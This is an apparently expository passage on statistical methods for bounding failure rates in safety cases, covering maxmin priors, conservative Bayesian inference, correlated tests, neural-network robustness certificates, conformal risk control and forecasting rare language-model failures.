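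Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choices with a set of priors, C. A person values each option by its expected utility under whichever prior in C is worst for that option, and picks the option with the highest such value:

choose f to maximise min E_P[u(f)], with the minimum taken over all P in C.

This is the maxmin rule. If C contains every chance of black between 40% and 60%, and utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $40 at worst. Either bet on urn A is worth $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by this rule. One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, says that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B shows why, because it gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

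In a safety case, the maxmin rule approves a system only if its expected failure rate is below the threshold under every prior in the set, provided rejection has a fixed value. The number to report is then the highest expected failure rate across those priors, which can differ greatly from a percentile. Take the earlier system with θ = 0.1 if it has a hidden fault and 0.00001 if not, and suppose the assessor can say only that the probability of a fault is between 0 and 4%. Every prior in that range gives a 95% bound of 0.00001, but the highest expected failure rate is about 0.004. With a threshold of 0.0001, the system would be rejected under the maxmin rule but approved on its 95% bound, whichever prior was used. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports pessimism about the prior, but only sometimes supports a pessimistic bound on θ.

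One objection to the maxmin rule is that it gives no weight to benefits that appear under all but the worst prior. Suppose drivers without the system fail to brake for 0.002 of pedestrians, and the system's expected failure rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.0021, depending on the prior. For every million pedestrians, the system could prevent as many as 1,900 failures or add as many as 100. The maxmin rule still favors unaided drivers, because the system's worst-case rate is higher than theirs. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a more demanding standard, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every prior. By that standard, neither option ranks above the other, so the maxmin rule adds caution that the evidence alone does not require.

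The rule can also lead people to abandon their own plans, a problem called dynamic inconsistency. Another of Ellsberg's urns has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance of winning, whereas "red or yellow" might have only a 1/3 chance, so the maxmin rule picks "black or yellow". Now somebody draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the person updates every prior and compares red with black. Red has at least a 1/3 chance, but black might have none, so the person now prefers "red or yellow". The person foresaw both possible announcements and still preferred "black or yellow" beforehand, even though neither announcement gives a reason to prefer it.

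A regulator deciding whether to approve a single system can avoid this problem. If rejection has a fixed value, planning to deploy if the tests are clean beats rejection under every prior exactly when deployment beats rejection under every updated prior after clean tests. The inconsistency can return when the regulator chooses between two untested systems, because the value of each option then depends on something unknown.

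It is also unclear how strong ambiguity aversion is in practice. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the points at which people were indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Even if people betting on urns were strongly averse to ambiguity, that would not show that a regulator should be when approval could save lives.

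### Belief and plausibility

An assessor can also report ignorance directly. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends doing this with two measures, belief and plausibility, because people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have little data and many gaps in their knowledge. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

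Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because the observer knows of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could also have stars. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would give a probability of 1/3. A maxmin decision-maker who loses money on a star would use 4/6.

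The same method can expose a gap in testing. For example, a braking system might be tested only in dry weather when 2% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain. If the system never fails in the dry and nobody knows how it performs in rain, the belief that the next demand will fail is zero and the plausibility is 0.02, ten times the threshold of 0.002. To keep plausibility within the threshold, the developer needs evidence of safety for at least 99.8% of demands.

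The gap between the two measures also shows how much a single probability can leave out. One of Lohn's imaginary experts has a belief of 0.25 in catastrophe and a plausibility of 0.25. Another has a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence on either side, so both experts would state a probability of 0.25, even though the first has complete information and the second has almost none.

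However, plausibility is an unreliable pessimistic number when experts disagree. Lohn considers two experts, one who assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another who assigns 20% and 80%. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining such judgements, gives a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives 32%. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming, and adds that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability when the evidence conflicts. Analysts also have more practice at estimating probabilities and checking them against outcomes than they have with belief and plausibility.

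### Bounds multiplied together

Safety cases often calculate a failure rate by multiplying several uncertain factors. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if there is fog, the detector misses the pedestrian and the driver does not step in. The assessor gives each of the three probabilities an independent lognormal distribution with a median of 0.01 and a log standard deviation of 1. The median of their product is one in a million.

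A cautious assessor might use the 95% bound for each factor. Each bound is e^1.645, or about 5.2, times its median, so the product of the three bounds is about 139 times the overall median. But all three factors are unlikely to be that bad at once. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √3, not 3, so the product's true 95% bound is e^(1.645√3), or about 17, times the median. With an acceptance threshold of 0.00005, the system fails on the product of the bounds (0.00014) and passes on the true bound (0.000017).

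The excess grows quickly with the number of factors:

| Independent factors | Mean ÷ median | True 95% bound ÷ median | Product of 95% bounds ÷ median | Actual confidence in the product of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 95% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 17 | 139 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 12 | 40 | 3,730 | 99.99% |

An assessor who multiplies three 95% bounds is in effect demanding nearly 99.8% confidence without deciding to. That confidence level also depends on how finely the assessor divides the problem, so splitting one factor into two can make the same system look worse. Regulators then can't compare safety cases properly, because a 95% bound in one may be far stricter than a 95% bound in another.

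The remedy is to keep the full distributions through the calculation and take a bound once, at the end. This answers the objection if the assessor knows how the factors depend on each other. If the same modelling mistake would make all three factors too low, multiplying their bounds may be right. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms raises the true bound from 17 to 56 times the median. Perfect correlation raises it to 139 times, exactly the product of the bounds, and raises the mean from 4.5 to 90 times the median.

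A bound that assumes nothing about the dependence between components can be too pessimistic to be useful. For a chain of m components that must all work, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the guaranteed reliability is zero whenever the components' average reliability is below 1 − 1/m. Four components that each work less than 75% of the time therefore have a guaranteed reliability of zero. Measuring how often the components succeed together can raise the guarantee. On data from a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 0.41 by using 14 measured statistics instead of ten. They also warn against using a fitted model of the dependence in place of missing measurements. If the model is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value and makes the stated confidence less trustworthy.

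## Worst-case expected failure rates from partial beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the two approaches by reporting the expected failure rate under the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. If the assessor states only 90% confidence that θ is below 0.0005, infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method takes the highest expected failure rate among them. Salako and Muhammad classify it as a form of maxmin choice between accepting and rejecting a system. The assessor doesn't have to defend a full prior, and the result still takes the worst few per cent of cases into account.

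### The bound from a single belief

The method began as an attempt to check informal reasoning. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of 0.0001 for the main protection system's software. At one stage the argument seemed to be that everyone was reasonably confident in 0.0001, so it was safe to claim only 0.001 and treat that as the true rate.

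Bloomfield and colleagues had worked out in 2007 when such a step is valid. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that θ is at most y, and will say nothing more. To make the mean as high as possible, move all the probability as far up the scale as this belief allows. The share 1 − x has to stay at or below y, so it goes to y itself. The remaining x goes to θ = 1, a system that fails every time. The expected failure rate therefore satisfies

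E[θ] ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

When x and y are both small, the last term is negligible and the bound is roughly the doubt plus the claimed rate. A doubt of 1% adds almost 0.01 to the bound, however low the claimed rate is.

To get an expected rate of 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, the assessor needs x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001, so x is about 0.0009. The informal argument therefore works only if the assessor is 99.91% confident that θ is below 0.0001, which is far more than "reasonably confident". An expected rate of 0.00001 requires more than 99.999% confidence in some lower rate. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

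Most of this severity comes from placing the doubt at θ = 1. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an expert who is sure that the true failure rate is at most 100 times the claimed rate. If the claimed rate is 0.0001, the doubt is then placed at 0.01 instead of 1, and the confidence required for a mean of 0.001 drops from 99.91% to about 91%. They add that such a limit is harder to defend.

### What a full distribution adds

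The lognormal curves from Bloomfield and colleagues, whose most likely rate is 0.003, also show how much an assessor gains by stating a whole distribution. A wider curve gives a lower probability that θ is below 0.01, the upper edge of one of the bands, called safety integrity levels, that an engineering standard uses to grade systems. When that probability is below about 67%, the mean is above 0.01. An assessor can therefore think that a system most likely belongs in the middle of the band, and give two-to-one odds that it is in that band or better, while the expected rate puts it in the next worse band.

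If the same assessor stated only 67% confidence that θ is at most 0.01, the worst-case mean would be about 0.34. The lognormal mean is 34 times lower because the lognormal distribution assigns only about a 0.1% chance to θ exceeding 0.1. That small probability may be reasonable, but it is a further belief that needs its own evidence.

The experiment with 12 safety experts allows a similar comparison. The experts gave their judgements in four rounds: after a 20-minute presentation of the system, after a chance to ask privately for more information, after seeing everyone's answers, and after a group discussion. Their mean failure rate was 0.01, the upper edge of the band, although they were about 90% confident that the rate was lower. Based on the 90% figure alone, the worst-case mean would have been 0.109, about 11 times as high. The experiment did not compare the judgements with a measured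 failure rate, so it can't show which mean was closer to the truth. Bloomfield and colleagues used it mainly to suggest that expert opinion is lopsided, with a long tail towards high failure rates.

### Doubt about the argument itself

For aircraft and nuclear plants, the required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing before deployment. The claim rests instead on the quality of the design and the checks, and sometimes the argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. They propose a formula with two levels. If the claimed rate q_L is correct with probability p_L, and the rate is no worse than q_H otherwise, then

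E[θ] ≤ p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H.

With q_H = 1, this is the earlier bound. Their example assumes 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion, and a worst-case rate of 0.001 if that claim is false. The worst-case expected failure rate is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 0.00001, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false.

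This changes which work is worth doing. If engineers strengthened the claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence, the bound on the expected failure rate would still be about 0.00001. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would cut it to about 0.000001, and so would evidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 when the main claim is false. A regulator who looked only at the 95% bound would miss both improvements, because that bound is at most one in a billion in every version of the example.

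The weak point is q_H, because someone has to justify the figure of 0.001 for a situation in which the main argument has already failed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest studying how often safety claims in an industry have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. A new type of system has no such history, and an assessor who cannot defend a ceiling below 1 has to go back to q_H = 1, which raises the bound from 0.00001 to 0.01.

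### Fallback claims

A safety case can reduce the effect of doubt about its main claim by including a weaker fallback claim that would probably hold even if the main one failed. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) points out that safety analyses often already contain the evidence for such a claim. This evidence goes unused because it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

Strigini's example has 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁷ and a worst case of 0.01, which gives a bound of about 0.001. Now suppose the engineers can also argue that if the main claim is false, there is still a 90% chance that the rate is at most 0.0001. The bound becomes

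0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011.

The fallback is 1,000 times weaker than the main claim, yet it lowers the bound by a factor of nine. More fallbacks can follow, each with its own probability of holding if all the earlier claims are false.

Those probabilities are easy to overstate. Suppose the main claim for a braking system rests on its camera and the fallback on a backup radar, and engineers tested both in the same simulator. If the main claim is false, the most likely reason may be that the simulator is unrealistic, which also undermines the evidence for the radar. If confidence in the fallback is 50% instead of 90%, the bound is about 0.0005, which is still half the bound without a fallback. A fallback lowers the bound most when its evidence comes from a different source than the main claim's.

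### Updating the bound after failure-free demands

The bound falls quickly once the system starts working. Before any tests, the worst case puts the doubtful share of the probability at θ = 1, but a system that always fails can't handle even one demand. Bishop and colleagues prove that after n failure-free demands the worst prior still consists of two points, with probability 1 − x at y and probability x at some higher rate z. The expected failure rate is then

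[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ y + x(1 − z)ⁿ z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ].

This is Bayes' theorem applied to two candidate systems, a good one and a bad one, each weighted by its chance of passing the tests. The worst z is intermediate, because a bad system with a very high z would almost certainly have failed during testing, and one with a very low z adds little to the mean.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply this to an assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a failure rate of 0.00001, and conclude that reaching a bound of 0.0001 takes about 1,000 failure-free demands. This matches the formula, which gives a bound of 0.0001 after about 940 demands and 0.000094 after 1,000. After 1,000 demands the worst z is about 0.0011, and a system with that failure rate has a one-in-three chance of passing the tests. The table compares this case with two from Bishop and colleagues.

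| Failure-free demands | 99% confidence in 0.0005 | 90% confidence in 0.0005 | 80% confidence in 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.0042 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00089 | 0.00085 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00054 | 0.000094 |

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how a developer can use the falling bound to deploy gradually.

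These bounds can be lower than the mean from an ordinary prior. With an acceptance threshold of 0.002, the braking system needed 498 clean tests to pass on its expected failure rate under a uniform prior. If the assessor instead starts with 90% confidence that θ is below 0.0005, the system needs at most 30, after which the worst-case mean is 0.0018. That starting belief is far more favourable than the uniform prior, which gives only a 0.05% chance that θ is below 0.0005. The bound is calculated from the worst case for everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but the 90% itself is accepted as stated, so the worry about developers choosing favourable priors still applies.

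The bound also levels off at the claimed failure rate. In the 80% case it is 0.000018 after 10,000 failure-free demands and 0.000011 after 100,000, and it never goes below the claimed 0.00001. This is because the worst prior puts the whole favourable share exactly at y, leaving no chance that the system is better than claimed. Bishop and colleagues concede that a real expert might find this too conservative, since most people would take a very long clean record as evidence of a very low failure rate.

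Bishop and colleagues offer two ways to lower the bound. The assessor can state a second belief about some much lower failure rate, or can give some probability to the system having no faults at all. Experts are poor at judging very low rates, and Bishop and colleagues think they would be more comfortable with the second option, because simple software with a formal proof of correctness might have no faults. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.0005, including a 50% chance that the system is fault-free. After 1,000 clean demands, the bound is 0.00019 instead of 0.00050, and it keeps falling towards zero with further clean demands.

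That option is of little use for learned systems. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow that a simple reactor protection system could be perfect, but not the software of a self-driving vehicle, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The assessor of such software has to either defend a belief that its failure rate is very low but not zero, or accept that the bound will level off.

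### A different worst case for each question

Conservative Bayesian inference can also produce a pessimistic confidence statement, by finding the lowest probability that θ is below the threshold rather than the highest expected failure rate. The prior that minimises this probability differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is the worst for every question, and that using one question's worst prior to answer another always gives an overly optimistic result.

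The 80% case shows the size of the error. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the prior that maximises the mean gives 92% confidence that θ is at most 0.0001. The true worst-case confidence is 81%, from a prior that puts the bad system just above 0.0001, where it has a 90% chance of passing the tests. The error is just as serious in the other direction, where the prior that minimises confidence gives a mean of 0.000027, less than a third of the true worst-case mean of 0.000094.

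The choice between an expected rate and a pessimistic bound can matter even more when the assessor is cautious about the prior. With a threshold of 0.0001, the system passes on its worst-case mean after about 940 failure-free demands, but guaranteeing 95% confidence that θ is below the threshold takes about 17,300. That is a factor of 18, compared with a factor of three under a uniform prior. A failure rate just above the threshold is the worst case for confidence because it is hard to detect, but it barely raises the mean.

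A third question is whether the system will handle the next m demands without failing. Researchers used to develop a separate method for each such problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025) treat the task as a collection of Bayesian inference problems, one for each prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, and look for the worst answer. Their solution covers any number of past successes and failures, and any number of intervals to which the assessor has assigned probabilities. The worst prior always puts all of an interval's probability at a single point, usually one of its ends.

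Under a uniform prior, a system needs 4,602 failure-free demands to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to θ being below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, the worst-case requirement rises to 46,861 demands. Leaving the distribution within those three intervals unspecified therefore requires about ten times as many tests. The gap shrinks as the assessor divides the scale more finely, and in the limit the worst case matches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

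If the assessor has assigned probabilities to only two intervals of failure rates, low and high, then after one failure the worst-case chance of handling future demands is zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. This happens because the worst-case prior places all of the low interval's probability at θ = 0. The failure rules out a perfect system, so only the high interval remains. To avoid this, the assessor needs a more detailed prior, supported by evidence that the system is very good but not perfect.

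### Whether the worst-case prior is too implausible to use

Nobody believes the worst-case prior. In the 80% case, it allows only two failure rates, one in 100,000 demands and about one in 900. The second rate also changes as testing continues, so no assessor could have written the prior down before seeing the results.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept both points. They reply that the assessor is not assumed to hold these beliefs. The assessor could have held them without contradicting any belief he or she had stated, so the evidence has not ruled out their consequences. In the 2025 paper, they call it misguided to complain that a bound of zero is too conservative, because the bound shows which unfavourable conclusions the evidence still permits.

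This defence is convincing when the system passes. If the worst-case mean is below the threshold, then so is the mean under every prior that fits the stated beliefs, so nobody has to argue about which prior is right. The defence is much weaker when the system fails, because a failure shows only that at least one compatible prior gives a mean above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, the system in the 12-expert study would pass on the experts' mean of 0.01 and fail on the worst-case figure of 0.109. A regulator who permanently rejected it on that basis would be ignoring most of what the experts said, and would do better to ask for another belief, such as a defensible ceiling on θ, or for a few dozen more tests.

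The worst-case mean is also poorly suited to weighing benefits against harms. An analyst who multiplied 0.109 by the number of demands would plan for 11 times as many failures as the experts expected. When experts have stated more beliefs about one system than another, comparing the systems' worst-case means may favor the better-documented system over the safer one.

### Tests that are not independent

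All the updates so far assume that test results are independent once θ is known. Salako and Zhao were the first to drop this assumption in conservative Bayesian inference. Their model has a second unknown, λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals θ, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. The assessor states a probability that the tests are positively correlated, and the method finds the lowest confidence compatible with that probability.

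Under this model, a growing record of clean tests first raises confidence in the system and then lowers it. To see why in a simplified case, suppose an assessor is 80% sure that θ is 0.00001 and assigns the other 20% to a value just above the threshold of 0.0001. The second column below assumes that all tests are independent. In the third, the assessor moves 0.1 percentage points of that 20% to the possibility that the system has the same failure rate, just above 0.0001, but gives the same result on every test in a campaign. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the campaign lasts.

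| Clean tests | Confidence that θ is below 0.0001, tests independent | The same, with a 0.1% chance of perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 3.5% |

A system with θ = 0.00001 has less than a one-in-20,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. After that many passes, the perfectly correlated system is a much better explanation of the clean record, even though the assessor initially thought it very unlikely. Salako and Zhao prove that the worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation and none to the system being perfect. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, make almost no difference when there are no failures.

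The effect can be large at realistic test lengths. In one example in Salako and Zhao's follow-up paper, a system passes 100,000 tests. The 99% bound on its failure rate is 0.000047 if the tests are independent, and 0.1 if there is a 0.35% prior probability that they are positively correlated. But confidence no longer collapses if the system might be fault-free, because passing every test is at least as likely with a fault-free system as with correlated tests.

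A record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a record with none. If the system fails occasionally and then works for a long time, its results can't be perfectly correlated, so the worst-case confidence can again approach certainty, though this may take a great many successes.

Tests without failures stop being informative when the most likely explanation for them is a fault in the testing. Salako and Zhao give the examples that the test cases may all be easy, or that the procedure for deciding whether the system failed may be missing failures. Running the same tests for longer cannot distinguish these faults from real reliability. An assessor would learn more by planting known failures to see if the procedure catches them, or by drawing test cases from a different source. The model is too simple for a vehicle that meets bad weather every winter, because it assumes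 that each result depends only on the one before and that the strength of this dependence never changes.

### Missing detail in the failure records

The method guarantees that no prior consistent with the same beliefs can give a worse result from the same evidence and statistical model. This guarantee does not cover evidence that the assessor never recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that watches a self-driving vehicle's planned actions and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and the operating log may record a failure without recording which kind.

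Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after a single failure it can change the result enormously. Suppose the assessor has stated only a minimum for the monitor's total failure rate. The worst-case prior may then be one in which a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake, such as needless interventions. If the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, the good monitor is ruled out, and no amount of later success restores confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the good monitor remains possible and confidence recovers. An assessor with the less detailed log therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors used a method designed to be conservative.

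An assessor who holds the stronger belief that neither kind of failure can be rarer than some tiny rate can regain confidence in both situations, but the number of correct decisions needed still differs greatly. In one illustration, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the kind of failure then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who doesn't.

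When there is no record of which kind each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst case for every possible split between the two kinds and reporting the lowest confidence. With two unlabelled failures, for example, the assessor would do the calculation for two needless interventions, for two missed dangers, and for one of each.

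## Failure bounds from tests of learned systems

The calculations so far started from a finished test record. To produce one for a learned system, a developer decides what counts as a failure, estimates how often each condition will arise in use, draws test cases in those proportions, runs the system on them and judges every result. Mistakes in these steps can matter far more than the choice between a mean and a bound.

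Suppose a system fails on one demand in 10,000, and an automated judge wrongly marks one good result in 1,000 as a failure. The measured failure rate is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate, and further tests make the assessor more confident in the wrong figure. A judge that misses half of the failures makes the failure rate look half as high as it is.

### Weighting tests by the conditions of use

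For a classifier, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, treat every input as a demand and define the failure rate as

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, a probability density describing how likely each input is in use. Their model can give either the expected value of θ or a confidence bound on it.

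Developers often oversample rare, difficult conditions in tests because they would otherwise collect too few cases of them. Suppose the braking system misses 3 of 5,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 40 of 1,000 in heavy rain. The table combines these results in four ways, using uniform priors.

| How the results are combined | Expected failure rate | Bayesian 95% bound | Result at a threshold of 0.002 |
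|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 tests pooled | 0.0073 | 0.0092 | fails on both |
| Rain for 10% of pedestrians in use | 0.0048 | 0.0061 | fails on both |
| Rain for 2% | 0.0016 | 0.0024 | passes on the expected rate only |
| Rain for 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | passes on both |

The system and its test results are the same in every row. A safety case that is sound for a dry region can therefore be wrong for a wet one.

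The share of rain is itself uncertain. If the developer thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the expected rate stays at 0.0016, because it depends only on the average share, but the 95% bound rises from 0.0024 to 0.0026.

Ordinary accuracy figures omit the weighting. Zhao, Huang and colleagues object that a standard test set rarely represents real use and covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Their model also uses evidence of robustness, which is how reliably a classifier keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but often wrong, so they count only answers that match the true label. This is practical because, in real image datasets, pictures of different things usually differ by much more than the small changes in robustness tests, so a slightly altered picture of a pedestrian can keep its label without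 anyone checking it.

However, a developer who makes 1,000 altered copies of each of 100 photographs gets 100,000 results from only 100 pedestrians. If the detector cannot recognise people in wheelchairs and none of the photographs shows one, the copies will not reveal the fault.

### A proposed certificate for neural networks

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate based on this kind of robustness testing. They complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't give an acceptable failure rate or a way to check that a system meets it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the acceptance threshold and the range of input variation the system must handle. They regard setting the threshold as a value judgement that engineers cannot derive, like setting a speed limit. The developer then has to show that an upper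 bound on the failure rate is no higher than the threshold.

A tool called RoMA does the first part of the calculation, for one image at a time:

1. It makes many randomly altered copies of an image that the network classifies correctly, keeping the changes within the permitted range.
2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and rescales them if they don't.
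4. From the fitted normal curve, it calculates the probability that a score will cross the level that counts as a failure.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images from one category, such as "pedestrian", and averages the results. To get a classical pessimistic bound, it then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For n images and confidence 1 − α, the margin is √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

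Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system. They borrow a threshold of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour from aviation and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The requirement is

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure in condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹,

where ωᵢ is how often condition i occurs. If glare affects a tenth of driving hours and may use up half of the total, for example, the system can fail at a rate of up to 5 × 10⁻⁹ during glare. The case study is a proof of concept, with no measured failure rates and no sample size.

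With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 0.015, so no system can get a lower bound than that, even if every image scores perfectly. Shrinking the margin to 10⁻⁹ takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than 70,000 years of testing at a million images a second, so no developer could obtain the certificate at this threshold. A classical bound computed directly from failure-free tests would need about 4.6 billion images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are very conservative and could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough.

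In other respects the bound is not conservative enough. RoMA starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the detector misses in the original photograph. If the detector misses one in 100 pedestrians in the original photographs, its failure rate is at least about 0.01, however robust it is on the rest. The tools also calculate a probability per altered image, whereas the threshold is per hour. A car that meets ten pedestrians an hour would need a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per pedestrian to meet the threshold.

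The normality assumption matters even more. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in a sample of 1,000 altered images. RoMA calculates it by extending the fitted curve. If one alteration in 100,000 makes the network fail badly, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, so the scores could pass the normality test and the calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ could still be 10,000 times too low. Levy and Perl list this among the threats to their method's validity.

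When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often failed the test of the normality assumption, even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% robustness against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is small relative to failure rates of 5 or 6% but 1.7 million times the threshold for the braking system, so these results are no evidence that the method works for very rare failures.

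### Guarantees on average and guarantees with high confidence

Many learned systems have a setting that makes them more or less cautious. For example, a pedestrian detector might score each image, and the car would brake if the score reached a cut-off. A lower cut-off means fewer missed pedestrians but more needless braking. There are two statistical methods for choosing such a setting from test data without a prior, and their guarantees differ in the same way as the expected failure rate and a pessimistic bound.

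Let R(c) be the true miss rate at cut-off c, ĉ the cut-off that the method picks, and t the acceptance threshold.

- Conformal risk control guarantees that E[R(ĉ)] ≤ t. The average is over all the test sets that the developer might have drawn.
- Risk-controlling prediction sets guarantee that P(R(ĉ) ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of possible test sets lead to a cut-off whose true miss rate is within the threshold.

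The second method is named after classifiers that output a set of possible labels, where a larger set is more cautious. Both methods also work for other kinds of loss, as long as the loss has a known maximum and never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The second condition also lets a developer choose the setting after seeing the results, which would normally make that setting look better than it is.

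Suppose the threshold t is 0.01 and the developer has 1,000 test images of pedestrians. Conformal risk control takes the highest cut-off at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ t, where k is the number of misses among n images. This allows nine misses, because the detector will miss the next pedestrian only if that pedestrian's score is among the ten lowest of the 1,001, which has a probability of 10/1001, just under 0.01. The other method takes the highest cut-off at which the classical 95% bound is within the threshold, which allows four misses.

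| | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling prediction sets, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed in 1,000 images | 9 | 4 |
| Average true miss rate | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Chance that the true miss rate is above 0.01 | 46% | 3% |
| Fewest images needed if there are no misses | 99 | 299 |

Both guarantees hold, but nearly half the developers who used conformal risk control would deploy a detector whose miss rate was above the threshold. Usually it would be only slightly above, but in about one case in 20 the true rate would be higher than 0.016. The stronger guarantee requires a lower cut-off, which causes more needless braking.

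If a regulator approves hundreds of unrelated detectors and every missed pedestrian counts equally, the average guarantee keeps the overall miss rate within the threshold. The 46% is harder to accept when a single detector goes into a million cars, because the regulator then gets only one draw from the distribution.

Conformal risk control also gives classical statistics something close to an expected failure rate. Its quantity, (k + 1)/(n + 1), is almost the same as the Bayesian mean under a uniform prior, (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean tests, the detector would therefore meet a threshold of 0.002 under conformal risk control but not under the other method, just as it passed on the mean and failed on the bound. But the classical average is over test sets, not over beliefs about θ, so it is not the probability that this particular detector will miss the next pedestrian.

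### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so each request has its own probability of producing a failure, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The failure rate θ is the average of these probabilities over all the requests in use, and a few requests can account for most of it. If one request in 100,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, θ is 0.000005. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including a request that can produce a harmful answer.

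Jones and colleagues try to predict such requests from the less dangerous ones that do appear in a test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, implies that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

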